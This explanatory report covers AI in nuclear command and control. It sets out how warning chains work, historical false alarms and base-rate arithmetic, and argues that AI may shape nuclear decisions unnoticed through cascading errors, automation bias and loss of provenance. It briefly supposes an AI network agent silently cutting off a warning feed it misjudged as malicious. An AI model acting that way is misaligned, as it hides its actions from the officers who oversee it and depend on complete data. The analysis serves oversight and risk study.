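# Unnoticed AI influence on nuclear decisions and acceptable risk in nuclear command

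## How nuclear decisions are made and where AI comes in

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and networks through which a state's leaders receive warning of an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and send orders to the forces that hold them. Computers have helped with this work since the 1950s. Artificial intelligence (AI) now helps with some of it, mainly by sorting sensor data and intelligence, and military planners want to use it for more.

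The United States, Britain, France and China have all stated that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. But a promise about who decides doesn't cover the information that person sees beforehand. An officer may not know that a trained model assembled the missile track on a screen from scattered radar returns, and a president may not know that a chatbot drafted part of an intelligence summary. Unnoticed influence means an effect of AI on a decision that the decision-maker does not know about or cannot detect. No set of safeguards rules it out completely, so part of the debate is about how much residual risk (the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place) a nuclear state can accept.

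Most of the detail below is American because the United States is the best documented case. Other states differ a good deal. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, describes a Russian network about as vast and old as the American one. China's is simpler and has no Cold War hardware to retrofit. India and Pakistan keep their command hubs close to their political centres and put them under collective oversight.

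### The five functions

John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who founded the Pentagon's first operational AI programme, separates two terms that people often run together. Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations. NC3 is the means of exercising it: facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, takes five functions from US military doctrine:

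- Force management: assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces.
- Planning: writing and revising plans for the use of nuclear weapons.
- Situation monitoring: collecting, assessing and passing on information about forces, possible targets and world events. Early warning, the detection of a possible missile attack and the judgement of whether it is real, belongs here.
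- Decision-making: assessing the situation and consulting on whether to use nuclear weapons.
- Force direction: carrying out the decision, including a decision to stop.

AI could be used in any of these functions, but the stakes differ greatly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) describes a workshop where 30 nuclear and AI specialists considered the functions one by one. They saw little risk in maintenance and force management, where a program that predicts part failures might even make weapons safer. They considered planning, targeting and decision support among the riskier uses.

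More than 200 systems carry out these functions, and most of them serve conventional forces as well as nuclear ones. A satellite link or an intelligence database may be used almost entirely for conventional operations and still matter in a nuclear crisis. This makes it hard to say where NC3 ends, which affects how much AI it can be said to contain.

### From sensor to launch crew

In *On the Precipice*, a study of NC3 modernisation, Hays (2026) expects infrared satellites to give the first sign of a ballistic missile attack by detecting the heat of the rockets. Large radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain watch the shortest flight paths, which run over the Arctic. Software at the command centres compares the incoming data with known markers of a launch, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic path, and automatically raises an alert when the data cross preset thresholds.

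According to Saltini and colleagues, an alert in the American system requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems, so that a fault in one cannot trigger an alert by itself. The rule may be looser in practice. Hays thinks a signal from the infrared satellites alone might be enough to wake the president.

Other programs calculate each missile's trajectory, likely point of impact and time to target, and check the tracks against intelligence databases. Human analysts verify the results, though software does much of the calculation. Officers then hold a series of secure conferences that connect the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the command in charge of nuclear forces. Each conference follows a script. The early ones assess the warning data. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, a missile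 attack conference confirms the details and coordinates the response, and a final conference oversees the sending of orders.

Only the president can order a US nuclear strike. A military aide stays nearby with the "football", a briefcase that holds war plans and communications equipment. The president proves his identity with codes from a card, the "biscuit", and picks from a set of strike options. Planners write most of these in peacetime and can adapt some during a crisis. This process already includes decision support, which is software that gathers, interprets or ranks information and options for a person who then decides. Saltini and colleagues describe command-centre programs that lay out the options and their consequences for leaders who are short of time.

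The National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, working with STRATCOM, turns the president's choice into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order. Software can compose the message once a human has decided. The order goes out by several routes at once, including satellite links and very-low-frequency radio, which reaches submerged submarines. Launch crews check it against codes they already hold, and two people must each confirm it and act. A bomber crew can turn back on a recall order, but nobody can disable an intercontinental missile once it has left its silo.

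### Minutes or weeks

There may be very little time for all of this. Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and at only minutes for missiles launched from submarines or from nearby.

The pressure is worst under launch on warning, which means launching one's own missiles when sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. A government might do this because it fears losing its missiles in their silos. It could instead wait for the first detonations, or ride out the whole attack and then respond. US plans contain elements of all three, and Washington deliberately leaves adversaries uncertain about which it would follow. A leader who launches on warning decides without the physical proof of an attack that a detonation would provide, and must rely on sensor data, the software that interpreted it, and whatever the people on the call happen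 to know.

But in a slowly worsening crisis, as Shanahan points out, leaders may have days or weeks. They would then rely on intelligence reports, satellite photographs, estimates of what the other side intends and papers setting out options. AI would influence their decisions more through analysts' tools and drafts than through radar software. Specialists at the 2025 workshop worried less about AI output that people have time to check. That seems right for any single piece of output, but less obviously right for an assessment that draws on dozens of reports when nobody has recorded which tools their writers used.

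### Three false alarms

Warning systems have reported attacks that were not happening, and people have seen through them in time.

On 5 October 1960, the new early warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, signalled a large Soviet missile attack. Its beams had bounced off the moon, which was rising over Norway, and the computer had no rule for rejecting echoes from so far away. Officers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, had good reason to doubt the warning because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting.

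On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet strike because data from a training tape simulating one had got into the live warning system. Officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, whose sensors showed no missiles. Hays notes that they held a threat assessment conference and did not escalate it to a missile attack conference.

Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* recounts the best-known case. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported five American intercontinental missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, broke protocol by refusing to report the alert as a confirmed strike, because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alert. Petrov said 30 years later that nobody would have objected if he had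 sent the report up the chain of command, and that his superiors were lucky to have had him on shift.

In each case, people caught the error using something outside the faulty output: public knowledge of Khrushchev's travels, readings from the sensor sites, or an idea of what a real attack would look like. The 1979 check was possible because officers could reach the sensors without going through the corrupted display. When a program merges the feeds before anyone sees them, the same check works only if the separate feeds remain available and someone has time to look at them.

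We cannot estimate a probability from these stories, because they are all alarms that ended well and became public, and the outcome in 1983 depended a good deal on who was working that night.

### What "AI" covers

The word takes in several kinds of software, which go wrong in different ways.

Rule-based software follows instructions written by programmers, typically in the form "if this, then that". The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can find the rule that produced a mistake. The 1960 alarm was a rule-based failure, because nobody had written a rule to account for the moon. An expert system is a more elaborate type that applies a store of specialist knowledge to each new case. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), today's missile warning relies on rule-based AI, which identifies a launch and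 its trajectory and passes the result to human operators for validation.

A trained classifier is a machine learning program that learns to sort things from examples, without anyone writing the rule. Agahi (2026) reports in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that Northrop Grumman was developing one for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is likely to be a missile. Classifiers can pick up patterns that no programmer would think to specify, but they tend to do badly when conditions differ from those in their training data, and nobody has recordings of a real nuclear missile attack to train them on.

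Large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are AI systems trained on large amounts of text. They can write, summarise and reason in ordinary language, but they can also state something false in fluent prose. A classifier usually gives a label or a score, while a language model gives a paragraph that an analyst can paste into a report, where it looks like any other paragraph.

An AI agent perceives its surroundings, makes choices and acts towards a goal, often over many steps and without a person approving each one. Many current agents are built around a language model. Shanahan expects armed forces and intelligence services to adopt them, and thinks it will be much harder to enforce what an agent must not do than to direct it towards a task.

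### What is publicly in use

The best-documented system that uses machine learning is NORAD's Pathfinder. Its makers built it to replace a process in which the command's regional sectors shared data by telephone. Air Force Times' *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats* (2021) reported that Pathfinder can combine data from more than 300 sensors into one shared picture. Operators have about 12 minutes to decide whether they think an attack is entering North American airspace, and the shared picture cut minutes from the time they took.

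Host, in *US Air Force contracts Kinetica for NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder data fusion effort*, describes how the Pathfinder system takes in raw radar data, fuses it and applies machine learning. Part of the job is to work out which sensor readings belong to the same object in the air. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that when the prototype was tested on scenarios in which NORAD's existing methods had fallen short, it alerted staff to problems the older systems had missed. This is good evidence of better detection, but a test on known misses doesn't measure how often the system would raise false alarms, the error that matters most for a nuclear decision.

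Other projects are at an earlier stage. Agahi describes a Pentagon plan, announced in September 2026, for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and point out connections analysts might miss. AI also helps protect NC3 networks from cyberattack, according to Scharre and Depp's *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026). They nonetheless judge that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to other uses of AI, such as planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

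Old equipment is one thing slowing the adoption of AI. The workshop's participants noted that much of the US system was too old to run modern AI in early 2025, and they saw the current rebuilding of NC3 as the time to decide where AI should be used. According to Salem, in *STRATCOM*, Admiral Richard Correll, STRATCOM's commander, told its 2026 symposium that the Pentagon was modernising NC3 and integrating AI at the same time.

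There is less evidence on language models. The Federation of American Scientists found it unclear from public reporting whether NC3 contained any generative AI, the family that includes language models. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI has begun, and point to OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with the US nuclear weapons laboratories and the agency that oversees them. That work is weak evidence for their conclusion, because the laboratories research weapons and their safety and do not issue warnings or transmit orders.

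Language models have reached the offices around NC3. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* reports that roughly 3 million people use the Pentagon's general AI platform, which offers ChatGPT. It also reports that in spring 2026 an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly flagged a Chinese ship as carrying parts related to nuclear weapons, and nearly set off an American operation to board it. One defence specialist said that an analyst appeared to have used a chatbot to help write the report. The details rest on press accounts, but if they are right, a tool that is not formally part of NC3 nearly caused a confrontation between two nuclear powers.

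### Why the accounts disagree

Published descriptions of AI in NC3 look contradictory. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Seven months earlier, participants in the workshop had agreed that AI was already in parts of early warning and signals processing. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Separating the hype from reality* (2025), Mishra went further and described AI as being integrated broadly throughout the NC3 enterprise. In March 2026 STRATCOM called AI "integral" to its mission.

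How much AI NC3 contains depends in large part on how AI is defined. The workshop found mostly "classic" AI in early warning, by which it meant programmed rules, and NC3 has contained AI in that sense for decades. A background paper in the same Federation of American Scientists document instead uses AI to mean systems that learn from data, as opposed to traditional rule-based ones, which excludes much of the software in today's warning chain. Shanahan's worries are about learned models, language models and agents, so he is clearly not referring to rules such as a heat threshold on a satellite feed.

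Sources also differ on where NC3 begins and ends. Mishra includes sensors and components that "feed into NC3". Shanahan writes about AI placed "directly" in NC3 and considers its spread through neighbouring systems almost certain. STRATCOM's word describes the mission of the whole command, which includes planning, analysis and a great deal of administration, so it does not identify any particular point between the sensor and the launch crew where AI is used.

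Differing definitions probably do not explain all of the disagreement. Pathfinder uses machine learning, and Mishra and Reiner treat it as part of the early warning that would detect incoming nuclear weapons. Early warning falls under situation monitoring, one of Shanahan's own five functions. His statement holds if Pathfinder counts as an air-defence system outside NC3, but looks doubtful otherwise. Whether Pathfinder belongs to NC3 matters less for unnoticed influence than for judging his statement, because data sorted by a learned model can reach the people in the chain either way.

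### The human in the loop

Having a human in the loop means that an action cannot go ahead until a person approves it. In the American chain, these people are the analysts who verify an alert, the officers who move the process from one conference to the next, the president, and the two people at the launch controls. The 2022 US policy on keeping a human in the loop covers actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who proposed an early version of the policy, complains in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that people misstate it as "no AI in NC3". He says the limit applies to the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that AI belongs throughout the rest of NC3.

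Requiring approval at each of these points lowers the risk of a mistaken launch, and so does requiring two independent sensors. Some risk remains because the program that combines the sensors' data may make an error even when both sensors work perfectly, and the analyst who approves the result may see only the combined data.

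## The case that AI will give leaders better information and more time

The officers in charge of American nuclear forces expect AI to help a president understand an attack sooner and have more time to choose a response. General Anthony Cotton (2024), then the commander of STRATCOM, argued in *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address* that software able to process vast amounts of data would allow "better informed and more timely decisions". He said STRATCOM was developing tools to support decisions in complex and urgent situations, but that AI must never make the decisions itself.

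Cotton gave more detail at a Washington think tank the following month. According to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), he said that if a president gave him an objective, he would much rather come back with options in "a couple of minutes" than ask for a couple of hours to work them out. He also wanted AI to help with intelligence products, keeping track of his own forces, and the terabytes of data that would otherwise "hit the floor".

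Admiral Correll, his successor, makes much the same case. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World* quotes him on using "data advantage" to gain "decision advantage". In his posture statement of March 2026, he called AI integral to STRATCOM's mission. In a speech that August, which GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* covers, he said the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly would have a "profound, possibly existential advantage". He admitted the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology to use.

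Decision advantage usually means understanding a situation and acting on it before an opponent can. A leader could have that advantage without having more time to think. Much of the argument about whether AI gives leaders more time depends on this distinction.

Published tests support the claims that AI can help combine sensor data and remove false missile tracks. For the other claimed benefits, officials have mostly explained how AI ought to help, without giving measurements.

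### Combining sensors

No single sensor tracks a missile's whole flight. Infrared satellites detect the rocket while its engines burn, and radars detect it only once it rises above the horizon. Fusion software matches their readings by time and position and revises the estimated path as new ones arrive. A missing reading is also evidence, because an object is less likely to be real if a radar should have detected it by now and hasn't.

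NORAD's Pathfinder already does this for air defence. It is the best evidence for the benefit, because operators using the shared picture reached their assessments minutes sooner. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) describes a broader project by the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces. The unit wants software that combines live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated account of space and missile threats. New data should reach the screen within five seconds, preferably two, and each alert should include a confidence score. The unit says existing tools have trouble distinguishing objects that fly close together, which is a serious weakness because one missile can release several warheads along with decoys.

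The tools would also have to work with degraded data, and companies would demonstrate them in an unclassified test environment, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026). Proposals were due on 24 September 2026, so this describes what the Pentagon wants. A demonstration on unclassified data could show that a product is fast, but it would be weaker evidence that the product interprets real warning data correctly. The unit also left open how much people would check the alerts, which could go to an analyst for review, run under a person's supervision, or feed "automated workflows".

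Some of the benefit doesn't depend on AI. Before he took command, Correll told senators in *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* that real-time data from a wider range of sources would make threat warnings more accurate. He didn't mention AI in that answer. More sensors help because they provide more independent observations of the same event. AI becomes useful when the readings arrive faster than people or fixed rules can match them up.

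### Telling missiles from false tracks

A false track is a path that software draws through a series of detections when no missile is there. *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), a Space Force press release, gives an idea of how common they are. Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month and get about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. That is roughly five real events a month and more than 200 false alarms a day.

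Northrop Grumman's classifier, a $5.4 million project, is supposed to reduce the number of false tracks. Its developers trained it on operational records, and it analyses dozens of features of each track. In a proof-of-concept study with more than 100,000 tracks, it cut the false ones by 80% without discarding any real event. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* gives the same figure for the Space Based Infrared System, the satellites that watch for missile launches. At the monthly volume above, about 1,300 false tracks would remain instead of 6,500, or 240 for each real event.

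This is a large and specific gain, but the 80% comes from a trial. The Space Force planned to begin live service in early 2025. Sodders doesn't say how many real tracks the study included. If the mix matched everyday operations, there were only about 80, and a system that misses 3 or 4% of real tracks could still catch 80 in a row. A larger share of real tracks would make the result more reassuring. The real events were presumably tests, space launches and wartime missile fire.

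It is also unclear whether operators would see doubtful tracks. In Defense News' *Northrop harnesses machine learning to aid Space Force missile parsing* (2024), John Stengel, a director at Northrop, says the system would mark a track as unlikely to be a missile and still show it to the operator. Sodders says the aim is to reduce the number of false events that operators see. Hiding doubtful tracks would save operators much more work than showing them with a label, but operators would then be unable to catch a real missile that the system had mislabeled.

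Stengel expects the problem to grow, because more sensitive sensors pick up more false tracks. A state that buys better satellites may need better filters to keep its operators' workload from growing. Engineers also have to add new foreign weapons to the training data, so the classifier is probably least reliable on a missile that nobody has seen in flight.

Agahi describes a related method, which compares the infrared signature of a suspected launch with the signatures of known missiles. AI could also look for faulty sensors by learning what a working sensor's readings normally look like and alerting operators to unusual patterns that suggest a malfunction. This makes sense in principle, but it would probably have done little about the false alarms of 1960, 1979 and 1983, because none of them came from a broken sensor. A classifier trained on examples of reflected sunlight might have helped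 Petrov more in 1983.

### How much one alert proves

When the base rate of real attacks (their share of everything a detector examines) is extremely low, even a very good detector produces mostly false alerts.

Suppose sensors pick up 100,000 suspicious events, only one of which is a real attack. Software checks each event and raises an alert for 99.9% of attacks and 0.1% of harmless events. It will almost certainly flag the real attack, but it will also flag about 100 harmless events. An officer looking at one of these alerts therefore has about a 1% chance of looking at the real attack.

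The general formula is:

P(attack given an alert) = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, c is the share of attacks the detector catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. With b and c fixed at the values above, better software changes the answer as follows.

| False-alarm rate | False alerts per 100,000 events | Chance that an alert is real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1% |
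| 0.01% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 0.1 | 91% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% is a big improvement, because officers would have 90 fewer false alerts to examine. Yet about ten out of eleven alerts would still be false. Catching 100% of attacks instead of 99.9% would barely change that proportion.

These numbers are illustrative because nobody knows the true base rate, which changes with politics. If one suspicious event in 1,000 were a real attack, as an officer might reasonably fear during a war between nuclear powers, an alert from the original detector would be about 50% likely to be real. Khrushchev's presence in New York was informative in 1960 because it made a real attack less likely. Agahi points out that AI may be good at detecting a launch but still lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat.

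A second sensor can reduce false alarms more than a better classifier can. Suppose an independent detector of the same quality also has to raise an alert. A harmless event will trigger both only one time in a million, and the chance that a double alert is real rises from 1% to about 91%. But nearly all of this gain depends on the two detectors making independent errors. If one in ten of the harmless events that trigger one detector also trigger the other, the chance falls to about 9%. Shared errors become more likely when a single program interprets both feeds, or when engineers train both classifiers on the same data. AI could therefore make each sensor more accurate and still weaken the protection that comes from having two.

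The confidence scores that the Defense Innovation Unit wants have the same problem. A score of 90% is reassuring only if nine in ten alerts with that score are real. Engineers can check this for test launches, but they have no record of nuclear attacks to check it against.

### Earlier warning, faster options and safer networks

Correll also hopes that AI can give warning before a launch. In his August speech, according to GovCIO Media, he said that AI could flag signs of change long before a human analyst would spot them. A model might learn the normal pattern of activity at a missile base from years of satellite images, then alert an analyst to a departure from it, such as launch vehicles leaving their garages at an odd hour. If this worked, it would be far more useful than saving a few seconds on radar data, because leaders might gain days to ask the other government what was going on.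 But the base rate is a problem here too, because exercises and maintenance cause far more unusual activity than preparations for nuclear war do. Correll's claim is plausible, but he gave no test results to support it.

When Cotton spoke of hours and minutes, he was describing faster comparison of options. Planning software would hold current data on forces, targets and flight times. If a president asked for new options, the software could rule out the impossible ones and estimate the timing and consequences of the others. Correll would add wargaming systems that quickly model how a mission might go.

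A plan that takes two hours to prepare is useless to a president who has 15 to 30 minutes of warning. In that situation, faster planning would give the president more options but not more time, and some of the new options might be more limited than the ready-made ones. In a slow crisis, it would save the staff hours of work. However, Cotton was expressing a wish, not reporting the results of a trial. Estimates of an option's consequences also depend on assumptions about how the adversary would react, which are much harder to test than flight times.

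AI could also give leaders more time indirectly, by helping to defend communications networks. At a 2025 panel that TWZ covered, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command wanted AI to choose the fastest and most secure route for a president's order. He said a human operator couldn't tell which routes were safe with signals going in "100 different directions". Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force thought AI could also find useful trends in cybersecurity data. A president who trusts that an order will get through even after the first detonations has less reason to launch on warning, so more secure communications might give a president time that faster radar software could not.

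AI's contribution to the progress in cybersecurity that Scharre and Depp mention is unclear. Correll told senators that the NC3 network's cybersecurity had made "tremendous strides" in two years, but he partly credited funding from Congress and didn't mention AI.

### Whether leaders would gain time

AI could give a president more time to decide whether to launch before enemy warheads land. It can't change the missiles' flight time, but it could help staff detect and assess the attack faster. Suppose the missiles take 25 minutes to arrive, detection and assessment take 8, and sending the order and launching take 7. The president then has 10 minutes to think. If software halves the time for detection and assessment, the president has 14. The minutes Pathfinder saved suggest that a gain of this kind is possible.

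Critics doubt that the president would keep those minutes, and part of their argument comes from Correll. Breaking Defense's *'No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,' STRATCOM chief says* (2026) quotes his warning that adversaries could use AI to support targeting "in ways that compress decision timelines and increase escalation risks". If an enemy's software can find mobile missiles or command posts within minutes, the country that owns them has to fear losing them sooner. If that enemy forced the decision five minutes earlier, the president would lose more time than the four minutes gained in the example above.

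Some military writers treat taking time away from the enemy as a goal. *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, presents AI as a way to speed up commitment to "constrain adversary response sets and compress opportunities for political intervention". The Defense Innovation Unit wants command software for the Space Force that will "expedite decision velocity". Neither example is specifically about nuclear weapons, but a government facing a very fast conventional attack may fear for its nuclear forces as well, because conventional and nuclear forces share so many systems.

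Competition makes it harder for either side to slow down. Neuman told the panel that if the military didn't consider AI, "then we're going to lose". A rival's generals presumably reason the same way. Shanahan notes that many of the experts who expect AI to be destabilising also see stabilising effects in some contexts. But the Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* quotes a passage in which he gives more weight to the risks of significantly accelerating nuclear decisions.

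Supporters of AI seem to be right about the last half-hour of a crisis, and skeptics about the days before it. Once missiles are in the air, their flight time limits how long a leader can wait, and faster assessment leaves more of that time for thought. Before launch, each country's pace depends on the other's, so faster tools can shorten everyone's deadlines. Nobody has measured the net effect, and doing so would be hard without a real crisis.

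Launch policy probably affects how much time leaders have more than software does. A government that planned to ride out an attack before responding would gain more time than any program could save. Correll told senators that he opposed lowering the alert level of American intercontinental missiles because their responsiveness complicates an enemy's plans to attack. As long as leaders keep the option of launching on warning, they may have to decide in minutes, and AI can only reduce how many of those minutes are spent on tasks other than deciding.

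### Human judgement without AI

Supporters of AI can reply that people also make mistakes without it, and that no state can staff every shift with someone who has Petrov's judgment. Agahi warns that analysts may struggle to process the growing amount of warning data quickly enough in a crisis. An operator who gets 1,200 false alarms for each real event has good reason to expect the next alarm to be false, and may be slow to react when one is real.

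This is a good argument against treating the present arrangement as safe, but it doesn't show that adding AI makes it safer. Showing that would require comparing the same people with and without the software. Ray, Conlon and colleagues (2024) come fairly close to such a comparison in *Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization*. They built a dashboard for infrared satellite data that contains a classifier, a filter for false data, a tool for comparing new tracks with old ones, and a program that recommends further data to look at. Six Space Force satellite operators tried it in a live session with simulated data.

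Ray and colleagues concluded that the dashboard was more usable than current operational systems. The operators and the software together also characterised the data more accurately than the software did alone, which is a reason to keep a person involved. But this comparison doesn't show whether the operators did better with the software than without it, and the test was very small, with six people using synthetic data.

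Neuman wanted to keep a person in the loop because AI is only as good as its data. If the data are corrupt, he said, no one can know whether the output is right, so a human has to make sure that the data are "exactly right". Yet he had just argued that a human operator couldn't tell safe communication routes from compromised ones. People who need AI because there is too much data to follow will have trouble checking that data for errors, especially if they see only what the software has selected. Cotton seems to have had a related worry. In the speech in which he promised better decisions, he also called for research into the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes".

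## The case that AI will shape nuclear decisions unnoticed

Few critics of AI in nuclear command expect a government to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. They worry more about what Shanahan calls indirect integration, in which AI enters the systems and offices around NC3 and affects the information behind a decision, perhaps without the leader knowing.

### Three meanings of "without human awareness"

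A warning that AI could shape nuclear decisions "without human awareness" can refer to any of these situations:

- No human decision: software detects an attack and sends the launch order by itself.
- Hidden use: a leader makes the decision without knowing that AI shaped the information behind it.
- Hidden error: a leader knows that the staff used AI but can't see that its output is wrong.

Most government promises rule out AI launching nuclear weapons without a human decision. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising a nuclear launch. Shanahan considers automated launch well understood and relatively easy to forbid. But these promises don't prevent hidden use or hidden error, because a human still makes the decision in both cases.

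Hidden use and hidden error also need different remedies. Labeling a report as written with AI's help would end the hidden use, but a reader could still miss a mistake in the report. Hidden use does no direct harm when the AI is right, but a leader who doesn't know AI was used has no reason to ask what it might have got wrong.

Awareness of AI's role also differs between levels. An image analyst may know that a classifier picked out a vehicle, while the president's adviser, several handovers later, does not.

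### Four routes into a nuclear decision

Shanahan describes four ways AI could contribute to a mistaken use of nuclear weapons, none of which requires giving a machine the authority to launch them.

An error in one system can spread to others. Suppose a classifier mistakes a convoy of fuel lorries for missile launchers. A fusion program adds the launchers to a shared map. A planning tool reads the map, marks the base as urgent and recommends more satellite passes over it, which produce more images for the same classifier to mislabel. Each program works as designed on the data it receives. Shanahan thinks the pressure of a crisis would make such loops worse through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

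He also expects trouble from emergent behaviour, which nobody programmed and which appears only when several components interact. Engineers who test each model separately wouldn't find it, and Shanahan says no current simulation can capture all of NC3 in a real crisis. When he wrote this in September 2025, he knew of no evidence that anyone had fielded AI that truly learns by itself.

Hidden use is most likely to come from AI in the conventional and intelligence systems that feed into NC3. One of Shanahan's examples is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by using AI to search drone footage for possible targets. A rule covering only AI inside NC3 wouldn't apply to Maven, even if a vehicle Maven identified later appeared in a nuclear briefing.

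Some of this influence would be easy to overlook because people wouldn't think of it as AI advising the president. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* describes an October 2026 order to test AI tools that help decide how secret a document should be. If such a tool rated a document more secret than it should be, an analyst who needed it might never see it.

Shanahan believes large language models in staff work are arguably a more immediate risk than AI inside NC3. He called the models of 2025 too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since then, but one of his reasons doesn't depend on their general ability. They have little real experience to learn from, because states have used nuclear weapons in war only twice and have seriously considered it in relatively few crises.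 A model's output could still end up in nuclear planning, sometimes without attribution, after someone used it for an ordinary task.

AI tools are certainly available in the Pentagon. GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, had almost 1.7 million users in July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*) and about half a million "power users" by September (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*). The press account of the Chinese ship incident gives a much higher figure of 3 million users. Either use has grown very quickly or that figure counts everyone with access, since the Pentagon employs roughly 3 million people.

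User numbers are weak evidence of AI use in nuclear work, because most nuclear plans and warning data are classified. Tucker reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) that the Pentagon had approved ChatGPT for unclassified tasks. But according to ExecutiveGov, the department signed agreements with eight companies in May 2026 to put AI on its classified networks. The agreements make it possible to use AI in nuclear staff work, though they aren't evidence that this has happened.

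Oversight has not grown at the same rate. In 2022 the Pentagon gave one office the job of overseeing responsible use of AI. By February 2026 that office had filled three of its ten posts, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

AI agents, the last of Shanahan's routes, can change the information people receive as well as describe it. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) describes agents that help run and defend the Army's part of the military network. If an agent wrongly judged a data feed to be malicious and cut it off, a warning officer might see fewer readings without knowing software had removed any. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, says that a human currently checks all the agents' work and that his headquarters is deciding, daily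 and weekly, which tasks to let them do alone.

Isabelle Williams, a senior director at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, makes a similar argument in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026). She says AI is already moving into intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, where it could affect how leaders interpret a warning or judge an adversary's intentions. She considers keeping a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, because it isn't clear what human control means if the person relies on an AI-generated assessment or has too little time to keep up without AI.

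Williams adds that the people who build frontier models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI. She calls the use of AI in nuclear operations an emerging reality, though her examples, Ukraine and Iran, are conventional wars. They show that armed forces will use these tools under pressure, but they are weaker evidence about what nuclear staffs do now.

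### One image, two reports

AI's part in an assessment can disappear without anyone hiding it. In a hypothetical tense dispute between two nuclear-armed states, an adviser to one leader thinks there is a 10% chance that the other side is preparing an attack. A classifier flags a satellite image of a missile base as showing launchers outside their garages and gives it a score of 0.6. The finding reaches the adviser by two paths.

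| Handover | What the next person receives | What drops out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier to image analyst | The image, the flag and the score of 0.6 | Nothing |
| Image analyst to the agency's readers | "Probable launcher activity", with a label saying that AI helped | The score |
| Agency report to daily summary, which a language model condenses | "Launchers have probably left their garages" | The AI label |
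| Classifier to a regional command, through a shared map | A launcher symbol on the map | The score and the fact that software placed the symbol |
| Regional command to the adviser's office | "Launchers seen outside garages" | The last trace of doubt and the link to the image |

The adviser now has two differently worded reports from two organisations. One still contains "probably", while the other reads like an eyewitness account. Neither mentions AI, and the adviser cannot tell from them that both began with the same picture.

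Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, uses AI so routinely that it created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. But someone who summarises one of these products won't necessarily include the disclosure.

Suppose that each report is five times as likely to appear when the other side is preparing an attack as when it is not, and that the other side is preparing an attack in 100 of 1,000 disputes like this one. The classifier flags 50 of those 100 cases (50%) and 90 of the 900 harmless ones (10%). Of the 140 flagged cases, 50 are real, so the adviser's estimate of the chance that an attack is being prepared should rise from 10% to 36%.

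If a second, independent source also reported launchers, it would confirm 25 of the 50 real cases and only 9 of the 90 harmless ones. The chance of a real attack would then be 25 out of 34, or 74%. The same calculation in odds is:

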